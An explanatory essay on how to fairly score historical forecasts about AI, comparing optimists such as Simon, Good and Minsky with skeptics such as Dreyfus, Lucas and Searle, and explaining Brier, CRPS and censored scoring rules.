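# Comparing the track records of optimistic and skeptical AI forecasters

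## What optimists and skeptics predicted, and what a fair comparison needs

Since the 1950s, people have made forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), predicting when, or whether, computers would do things that only people could do at the time. The forecasters have included the field's founders, philosophers, journalists and investors, and their answers have ranged from a few years to never.

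In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. The librarian Mortimer Taube was a skeptic. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Taube argued in a 1961 book that translation takes intuition, because the elements of one language do not map one to one onto those of another, and that computers cannot have intuition. Computer programs now translate for millions of people every day, whether or not they use intuition to do it.

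Each kind of claim has a standard verdict. The first is that people in AI always overpromise. *AI Perception vs Reality*, by a panel that Rodney Brooks of MIT chaired, describes repeated cycles of hype since 1956 and says that every such bubble bursts. Newport gives a recent example in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, recalling promises that digital employees would start work that year and quoting Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "overpredictions going on in the industry."

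The second verdict is that skeptics are always proved wrong. Matthews gives a first-hand version in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, criticized effective altruists (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) for worrying about a technology that did not exist. Eleven years later, Matthews calls that judgment plainly wrong.

The two verdicts do not contradict each other. If one person predicts an event for 1967, another predicts it will never happen, and it happens in 1997, both were wrong. The open questions are who was more wrong and whether the answer holds beyond chess.

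### The terms

An *optimist* about some AI ability expects it sooner than most contemporaries do, and a *skeptic* expects it later or never. The terms describe only views on timing. Many of the people Matthews met in 2015 were optimists in this sense because they thought AI might come quickly, even though they feared it could end in catastrophe. The terms also depend on the period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% expected them to take more than 50. A prediction of fifteen years was therefore optimistic in 1972, but could be skeptical in a decade when most colleagues predicted five.

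Forecasts also differ in form. A *dated forecast* is a claim that something will or will not happen by a stated year, such as Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. An *open-ended forecast* gives no year when anyone could judge it correct. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one in 1963 when he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

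An *impossibility claim* is the stronger claim that machines, or machines of a stated kind, cannot do the thing at all. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a well-known one in 1961. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect states that the system cannot prove that very sentence. Lucas argued that a machine could not recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence and that AI was therefore impossible. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count such claims as predictions, since anyone who believes them should expect a different future. But they point out that Lucas's argument puts no limit on what an intelligent machine could do. The strongest testable prediction they could draw from it was the much weaker one that self-reference would cause trouble for advanced AI.

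Much then depends on a claim's *scope*, meaning whether it covers all machines, one method, or the machines of its day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report for the research institute RAND, often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser found that Dreyfus elsewhere made clear he meant a digital computer programmed with the symbolic, rule-based methods of the time. One success by any digital computer would refute the broader claim, but the critique looks good on the narrow reading, and Muehlhauser judged it largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Newport reports the view of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) would never deliver what companies promised of AI agents. That claim covers one technology, so a success by some other kind of machine would not refute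 it.

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. Surveys often ask about a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A *milestone* is a single named achievement whose arrival can be dated, such as winning a mathematics contest. Early researchers tended to conflate milestones with human-level AI. Muehlhauser documents that some of them believed finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human thought. But computers mastered chess with techniques of little relevance to other tasks, as the historian Thomas Haigh observes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. A forecaster can therefore be right about a milestone and still be badly wrong about what it would mean.

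The same person can be optimistic in one forecast and skeptical in another, even within one essay. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, yet expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical environments and face-to-face services. Shannon, in the same 1963 article, expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which searches for solutions by rules of thumb. He expected nothing spectacular over that period from simulated networks of neurons, and thought first-rate machine translation would need a formidable further step. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, is a present-day example, having checked futurists' predictions and found them generally wrong while arguing since 2015 that people underestimate how far AI can displace workers. A fair comparison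 therefore has to classify individual forecasts rather than people, because someone like Shannon made forecasts on both sides.

### From 1956 to December 2026

AI took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Muehlhauser dates the peak of hype from then to about 1973, but adds that later writers often exaggerate it. In 1966 an official American committee gave machine translation such a poor assessment that US funding for it dried up, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that preceded deep cuts in Britain. After that, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. But the field kept growing. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, which casts doubt on the familiar story of a collapse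 in the 1970s.

The 1980s boom centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. One that configured computer orders saved Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Companies then found that they needed new experts to maintain the software meant to replace experts. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump. Muehlhauser thinks this wave of enthusiasm was mostly about narrow commercial software. According to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted in 1984 that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. The failure of the boom counts against forecasts like his, but it has much less bearing on forecasts of human-level AI, because few people were making them at the time.

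Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, took off after one such network won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012. The surprises then began to favor optimists. Computers reached the top level at Go, neural networks predicted the structure of proteins, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some people remained skeptical. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh tried ChatGPT on six altered versions of a famous probability puzzle, got the wrong advice each time, and wrote that building text one word at a time worked against new ideas and insights. The puzzle results applied to the ChatGPT of that time, but the remark about new ideas concerned the method itself and has held up poorly. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the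 most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

Ordinary work is harder for these systems than that suggests. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and research planning. In October 2026 the best two scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They say benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, give a rosier picture because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for them. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the newest from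 Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks the models relied on existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Models are also uneven at operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on one test of this skill, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the newest Claude model "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI). Observers can therefore disagree about whether the event in the oldest forecasts has nearly happened or is still some way off.

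### Three questions for the evidence

Judging whether optimists or skeptics were closer requires forecasts from both sides about the same task, with the same scope and from about the same time, because an optimist's miss does not make the skeptic right. The comparison should also make some allowance for people who left no forecast. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered Marvin Minsky's bets on machine abilities by asking how long everyone would have to wait, and ended by saying that he did not know what was going to happen. Pierce's doubts look sensible today, but they can't be scored because they include no date.

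A fair comparison needs to check whether each side erred in one direction or only on certain tasks. If optimists were always early by a similar factor, a reader could correct for it by stretching their dates. Recent cases suggest that the correction may not be so simple. Matthews notes that two AI analysts, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, were very accurate about 2025 and mostly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay struck many readers as extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, but Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. Forecasts for AI agents in the workplace in 2025, however, were too high. Discounting all these forecasts for hype would have improved the ones about agents but made the ones about revenue and investment worse.

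Matthews thinks past accuracy tells us whom to believe now, and gives much more weight to the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago. But it is hard to decide who belongs to that group. Matthews concedes that its members disagree widely, and mentions the Extropians, a circle of 1990s futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. The two groups overlapped, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI-risk institute MIRI, participated heavily in the Extropians' mailing list. Credentials are no safer a guide. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth founders should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, but that Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

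Each kind of evidence on these questions has flaws. Famous statements are easy to find, but people remember the striking ones and often drop the context. Lists of failed predictions select for failure. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes only claims whose deadline has passed, which excludes predictions that something will never happen. Its 23 names are mostly over-optimistic, with Dreyfus as a too-pessimistic counterexample. Forecasts by both sides on the same task allow the fairest comparison, but they are scarce, and whoever picks the task can tilt the result. Collections of published dates depend on where the collectors looked. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of one set of 65 forecasts to three groups: the first AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and the subjects of a single interview series. Surveys reach people who would not otherwise publish a date,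 but the answers depend on the wording, and the 1972 survey apparently did not ask how confident respondents were. Tournaments and similar exercises collect forecasts for later scoring, but mostly over short periods and on topics the organizers chose. About half of the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development. Personal scorecards are usually graded by the forecaster. The State of AI Report, an annual review, had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses on 69 forecasts by its own grading. Such grades need outside checking. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own grading proved very inaccurate. Public bets avoid self-grading but cover only questions on which two opponents could agree terms.

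## How to score "within ten years", "in centuries" and "never"

The form of a claim about AI determines when it can be proved wrong. A 1958 prediction that a computer would be chess champion by 1968 could be checked at the end of 1968. Waiting could never confirm a prediction that no computer would ever be champion, but the first computer champion would refute it. The table gives the four common forms of claim about an event and a stated year Y.

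| Claim | When it turns out right | When it turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "By year Y" | When the event happens, if that is by the end of Y | At the end of Y, if the event has not happened |
| "Not before Y" | When Y begins, if the event has not happened | When the event happens, if that is before Y |
| "In centuries" | Only after centuries, and only if someone has fixed how many | When the event happens, if that is within the first century or two |
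| "Never" | Not by waiting; only a proof of impossibility would do | When the event happens |

A forecast of "by year Y" can always be scored by the end of Y, and "not before Y" can be scored by the start of Y. "In centuries" combines the claim that the event won't happen soon, which could be proven wrong any day, with the claim that it will happen eventually, which has no deadline. As long as the event hasn't happened, someone who says "in centuries" and someone who says "never" have made the same prediction about every year so far.

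A simple count of hits and misses is unfair to skeptics. Optimistic claims with dates can be scored once the date passes, and some turn out right and others wrong. Unless someone proves the thing impossible, a "never" can be scored only when it fails. Without such proofs, every "never" in a list of settled claims will be a miss, even if most of the claims still open are true.

### Scores for probabilities and dates

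Counting hits and misses also ignores how sure people were. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability p and the outcome o, with o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

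Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that statisticians trust this formula because it is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, so the forecaster does best by setting p equal to q.

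Most of the old arguments about AI concern when something will happen. A full forecast of a date is a curve F(t), the probability that the event will have happened by time t. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the curve with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

Here T is the time of the event, and 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The score amounts to asking "has it happened yet?" at every moment and adding up the Brier scores. If the forecaster names a single year, F jumps from 0 to 1 in that year. The squared gap is 1 between the forecast year and the true year and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the error in years. A forecast that names one year and a forecast that spreads probability over a century get scores in the same unit.

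Gneiting and Raftery also warn, drawing on weather forecasting, that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. AI tasks probably differ at least as much in how predictable they are, so we learn little from comparing a skeptic's good average on household robots with an optimist's average on board games.

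### Events that have not happened yet

The CRPS can't be calculated without the date of the event, and for many AI forecasts there isn't one yet. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) defines such a case as *right censored*, meaning we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time. Censored cases can be the great majority. In *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati, Duan and colleagues used hospital records of over 3 million patients, of whom about 2.6% had a recorded date of death. An estimate of life expectancy based only on those patients would be far too low. Similarly, dropping every AI forecast whose event hasn't happened yet discards the cases in which skeptics have been right so far.

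The standard solution uses whatever is known. If the event happened at T, the scorer takes the density f(T), which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that year. If it has not happened by the scoring date c, the scorer takes the survival probability 1 − F(c), the chance the forecaster gave to its still being outstanding. The loss is the negative logarithm:

loss = −log f(T) if the event has happened, −log(1 − F(c)) if it has not

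*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* proves that this rule is strictly proper. Under it, a person who says "never" with certainty has no loss until the event happens and an infinite loss once it does. Avati and colleagues object to the logarithmic rule partly because it penalizes confident errors so harshly that forecasters spread their predictions too widely.

They proposed a censored version of the CRPS instead. If the event has not happened, the scorer counts only the probability placed before the scoring date. If it has happened, the scorer also counts the probability placed on later dates, however distant. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that later work found this version is not always proper. This matters for people who say "in centuries". Suppose a forecaster thinks an event will come either within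 ten years or in about three hundred, and expects to be scored after ten. If the event comes early, the three-hundred-year half of the forecast adds a large penalty. If it does not, that half adds no penalty, whatever later date it names. The forecaster can therefore expect a better score by lying and saying "eleven years" instead of three hundred.

Jonkers and colleagues derive a version for a known scoring date, c, that removes that incentive by stopping the integral at c whether or not the event has happened. It rewards honesty only about the period up to c, so two forecasters whose curves agree until then get the same score even if they disagree about later centuries. Their more general result also assumes that the end of the observation period carries no information about the event. This is plausible when a hospital study runs out of money, but less so for AI, where people often write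 retrospectives because something has just happened.

### Chess champion by 1968, or never

Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years shows how much the choice of date and rule can matter. Simon made the forecast at a meeting in 1957 and published it with Allen Newell in 1958, as Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed in an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Ten years from publication gives a deadline of 1968. A hypothetical skeptic might have replied in 1958 that no computer would ever be champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after Simon's deadline.

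The forecasts can be scored by checking at the end of each year, starting in 1968, whether the predicted event has happened yet. Starting earlier would be unfair, because "by 1968" doesn't commit anyone to an answer for 1963. The optimist has to answer yes every year, which is wrong for the 29 years from 1968 to 1996 and right from 1997 on. The skeptic has to answer no every year and so has the opposite record.

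| Scored at the end of | Optimist's wrong years | Skeptic's wrong years |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13 | 0 |
| 1996 | 29 | 0 |
| 2010 | 29 | 14 |
| 2025 | 29 | 29 |
| 2026 | 29 | 30 |
| 2046 | 29 | 50 |

The skeptic stays ahead for 27 years after the claim was refuted, draws level in 2025 and falls behind only in 2026. These totals are the CRPS, counted in whole years and cut off at the scoring date. Because the ranking depends on that date, a writer who chooses it after seeing the result can decide which forecaster comes out ahead.

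Changing the rule can do the same. The skeptic wins if forecasts are scored only on whether it happened by 1968, but if they are scored on whether it happened at all, the optimist has been winning since 1997. Under the CRPS with no cut-off, the optimist's error is 29 years, while the skeptic's became infinite when Deep Blue won. Someone who had said "in two centuries", meaning 2158, would be off by 161 years. The logarithmic rule gives both the optimist and the skeptic an infinite loss, because each was certain of something false, so it can't rank them.

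The logarithmic rule becomes more useful if the forecasters admit some doubt. Suppose each had assumed that the chance of a computer becoming champion was the same every year until it happened. An optimist who was 90% sure of a champion by 1968 would have given the year 1997 a probability of about 3 in 100,000. A skeptic who allowed a 1% chance per decade would have given it about 1 in 1,000, more than thirty times as much, and would score much better. But an optimist who was only 50% sure of 1968 would have given 1997 nearly 5 in 1,000, almost five times as much as the skeptic, and would score better. Once the event has happened, the result no longer depends on the scoring date, but it still depends on how confident the two forecasters were, which we can't infer from "within ten years" and "never".

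The right rule depends on the purpose. Counting wrong years makes sense for someone who had to plan each year around whether the ability existed, and for that person the skeptic was the better guide for decades. The logarithmic rule is better for judging whose view of the future better matched what happened, but it needs probabilities. Under any rule, the scorer should fix the date beforehand, or at least show the result for several dates.

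Predicting no change is an easy way to build a good record. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other great catastrophe. The first catastrophe will take 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say roughly 0% will have better records than people who correctly say 2%. The Brier score hardly corrects this even when the catastrophe comes. If it comes in year 50, the yearly penalties add up to 0.98 for the person who said 2% and 1.00 for the person who said 0%. Under the logarithmic rule, the totals are about 4.9 and infinity. A run of correct "not yet" answers about AI is therefore weak evidence that the skeptic knew anything about AI.

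In the 1998 emails, Simon called the four predictions in the talk "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not explain how he was scoring them. The chess prediction counts as a success only if the scorer ignores its ten-year deadline.

### Vague words and changed criteria

The chess forecast is unusually clear, but its wording still leaves room for argument. Conversable Economist reprints Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". Deep Blue beat the champion in a six-game match, but that did not give it the title. A very literal reader could use the exception to argue that the forecast can't be scored.

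The other three predictions are harder to judge. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an "important" new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, but they did not say who would judge the theorem's importance or how many critics had to agree. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", a condition so loose that few psychological theories seem likely to fail it.

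Skeptics often say that a machine will never *truly* understand or *really* think, which sets a standard without a threshold. Turing (1950) addressed this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that if ordinary usage determined what "machine" and "think" mean, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A forecaster can attach a pass rate and a year to that game. This is impossible for "truly", because the word often refers to whatever a machine would still lack even if it behaved perfectly.

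Sempere reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a testable question. Unless forecasters spend a great deal of time on definitions, they can end up talking about slightly different things. Sempere recommends a compromise from the think tank CSET, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. A similar approach would help with claims of unclear scope. If a 1965 author wrote that computers cannot do something, without saying whether this meant the computers of 1965 or all computers, a scorer can grade both readings and report both results.

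Forecasters also revise their criteria after the fact. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues discount this because they read his 1965 paper as strongly suggesting that progress was bounded, and he claimed in it that the boundary might be near. They advise scorers to use only the words written at the time, partly because people misremember their own failed predictions as correct. The rule is sound, but scorers must still interpret those words. Muehlhauser, as described above, read Dreyfus as attacking only the symbolic programs of the day. Scorers can still count a later clarification as a new forecast, dated from when its author made it.

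### Turning an argument into a testable claim

Some claims seem to have no observable consequences. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, proposed getting testable predictions from them by looking for what they imply about the behavior of AI systems.

Often a prediction needs little interpretation. Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which can be scored as written. When the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" for 2040, the scorer had to read the paper closely to find out what would count as one. Philosophical arguments are the hard cases, because the scorer has to work out what else a person convinced by the argument would probably believe.

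One of their examples is Lucas's argument from Gödel sentences, which they reduce to the milder claim that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They think this version is more likely to be true. But it has no date, and almost any difficulty with a self-referring program would satisfy it, so Lucas would deserve very little credit if it came true.

Their other main example is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following a rule book to answer Chinese messages. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand anything, however well it performs. On its face, this implies nothing about what computers will do, since Searle assumes perfect performance.

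Armstrong and Sotala get a prediction out of it anyway. People talk about consciousness, notice it in others and act on it, and it is presumably easier to seem conscious if one is. So imagine two projects, one that writes advanced algorithms and one that modifies human brains. A person who accepts Searle's argument should expect the brain project to be likelier to produce something that seems conscious. In the 2014 version, Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from Searle's paper:

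- Philosophical work on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- The symbolic AI of the time would fail, because its builders mistook labels such as "red" and "block" for an understanding of red blocks.
- Other things being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

They judged the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic methods, and thought it too early to judge the one about brain-like components. That move is reasonable evidence for the prediction about symbolic AI, but it doesn't show that philosophy helped anyone build something better, so "correct" seems too generous a score for the prediction about philosophy. The systems that now converse most convincingly are programs running on ordinary chips, which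 counts somewhat against the prediction about brain-like components. But other things have hardly been equal, because much more money has gone into programs than into anything made of brain tissue. Searle's defenders could fairly add that he never made any of these predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala accept that authors may disown the claims extracted from their work. They also see the risk of abuse, and recall Schopenhauer's advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claim as far as possible and shrinking one's own. A scorer could decide Lucas's record by choosing between two claims he never wrote. A hostile scorer could extract "no machine will ever produce important new mathematics" and declare it refuted by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which, Williams reported, independent mathematicians have confirmed. A friendly scorer could extract "self-reference will cause trouble"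 and record a success.

Some arguments that sound like proof that general AI cannot exist contain almost nothing to score, and their entries in a table of forecasts should be blank. For example, the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used a set of mathematical results, the "No Free Lunch" theorems, to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala point out that the theorems are still consistent with an algorithm that outperforms every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

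### When an argument is not a forecast

Skeptics can object to the whole exercise on the grounds that an argument about what is possible in principle is not a forecast. They can say that people should judge it like any other argument, by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows.

Lucas and Searle have good grounds for this reply. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), Lucas complains that critics keep refuting claims he never made. He had allowed in the original article that people might one day create something of silicon with a mind of its own. His argument was a method for answering anyone who offers a particular machine as a complete model of a particular mind. If the machine is inconsistent, it will assert anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, and so is no model of a mind. If it is consistent, it differs from the mind because it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove,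 but that a person who knows the machine is consistent can see to be true. Lucas did not claim that minds are better than all computers, and he accepted that machines can often beat them.

Searle also limited his claim. In Scientific American in 1990, he wrote that it might be possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and that nobody yet knew. He denied only that running a program was enough by itself to make a machine think. People who cite him for the view that machines will never think greatly overstate his claim.

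Critics have evaluated these arguments without waiting for any event, and their objections would be no stronger or weaker if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, disputed his argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" but declined to defend the view that minds are machines. Hilary Putnam objected that the argument requires a person to know that the system is consistent, which a person cannot know. Armstrong and Sotala found a hidden assumption that a real program running on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, who can prove everything provable, than like a human being.

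The reply therefore succeeds for Lucas and Searle. But if no machine's success could count against an argument, a skeptic can't cite machines' failures, including the optimists' missed deadlines, as evidence for it. The 29 years between Simon's deadline and the first computer champion, for example, did nothing to support Lucas.

The exemption also does not cover every claim about what is impossible in principle. Armstrong and colleagues compare such claims with the conservation of energy, which is both a statement of principle and a forecast that every perpetual motion machine will fail. Many attempts to build one have failed, which is real evidence for the principle even though nobody can confirm it for all time. A claim that machines cannot do some task is the same kind of statement, although failures by the small computers of the 1960s tested it only weakly. A skeptic has made a forecast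 if a machine that did the task would surprise them. A skeptic who would say the machine was only simulating has not made one, and has no grounds for saying that the machine is unlikely to arrive.

A skeptic can get a score without giving up the word "never" by specifying a task, a class of machines, a judge and some probabilities. For example, a skeptic might give a 10% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have done a research analyst's whole job for a year, with no more supervision than a person gets, to the satisfaction of the employer's usual review. The skeptic could put the chance at 20% by 2040 and 35% by 2100, which leaves 65% for "later or never". If the event has not happened by the end of 2030, the skeptic's Brier score is 0.01, against 0.36 for an optimist who said 60%. If it has happened, the skeptic scores 0.81 and the optimist 0.16.

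## What the best-known forecasters said about machine intelligence in general

Hardly any famous forecasts about machine intelligence included a probability, and several didn't give a year. Later writers have shortened many of them to a phrase, so the original wording matters. The forecasts most relevant to human-level AI are about intelligence as a whole, because a forecaster can be right about chess or translation and wrong about everything else.

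### Turing, Good, Simon and Minsky

In 1950 Turing expected that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would do well at the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer had more than that on its hard disk in 2000. Nobody had written the program by then, and chatbots that can hold a convincing conversation arrived in the early 2020s, about twenty years late.

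Turing also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted." That had not happened by 2000. Many people now say that chatbots think, but others still contradict them.

Muehlhauser traced a series of forecasts by the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that someone would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby, educate it and ask it to design a better machine. He expected all this by 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he called it "more probable than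 not" that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his date sixteen years later, or two years for each year that passed. All his dates were too early. His 1970 range ended in 2004, and 22 years later no machine surpasses people at everything. But Good is easier to score fairly than the other optimists, because he gave ranges and admitted doubt. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, his 1965 forecast has a Brier score of 0.30, while a 90% forecast would have scored 0.81.

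In 1960, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do." People usually quote this without the surrounding passage, in which Simon applied the economic principle of comparative advantage. This principle explains why a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. He argued that even if machines could do every job, people would keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure.

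Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was talking about anything like HLMI. He is right, because HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers, and Simon separated what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would still do "economically". But Simon's technological forecast, which had a deadline of 1980, failed badly. His economic forecast, which he called armchair analysis, has been much more accurate, since people still do most of the work that involves rough ground and awkward objects. Armstrong and colleagues describe the likely reason, Moravec's paradox, which is that abstract reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take enormous amounts.

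Simon had also said in 1957 that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He set no date by which the forecast could be judged wrong, so optimists make open-ended forecasts too.

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but "may" makes it a weak prediction. He was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s and the forecast failed. Minsky seems to have thought that the hardware was nearly good enough by then. In 1961 he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be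 as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he considered it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

This confidence was less foolish than it looks now. Minsky, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. In their proposal, the organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they promised "a significant advance" from ten people working for two months. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well planned. The organizers had often reduced complicated problems to simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that had once taken highly skilled people, and there was no reason yet to suspect that parsing English would be much harder. But a critic in 1955 could have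 pointed out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months after the machine reached genius level, its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that this was somewhat wishful and suggested 15 years instead.

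Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when it appeared and issued a letter denouncing the article. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, mentions a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy survives. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had agreed with McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Minsky's recollection of agreeing with McCarthy is weak evidence, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981.

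The article's other errors do more to discredit it. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, but in Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. Raphael said the team had been changing computers during the visit and had demonstrated nothing.

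A fair scorer should leave the *Life* quotation, with its forecast of three to eight years, out of Minsky's record. That leaves the 1967 prediction of a generation, which he wrote himself. The error is then much smaller, though Minsky still wasn't a cautious forecaster.

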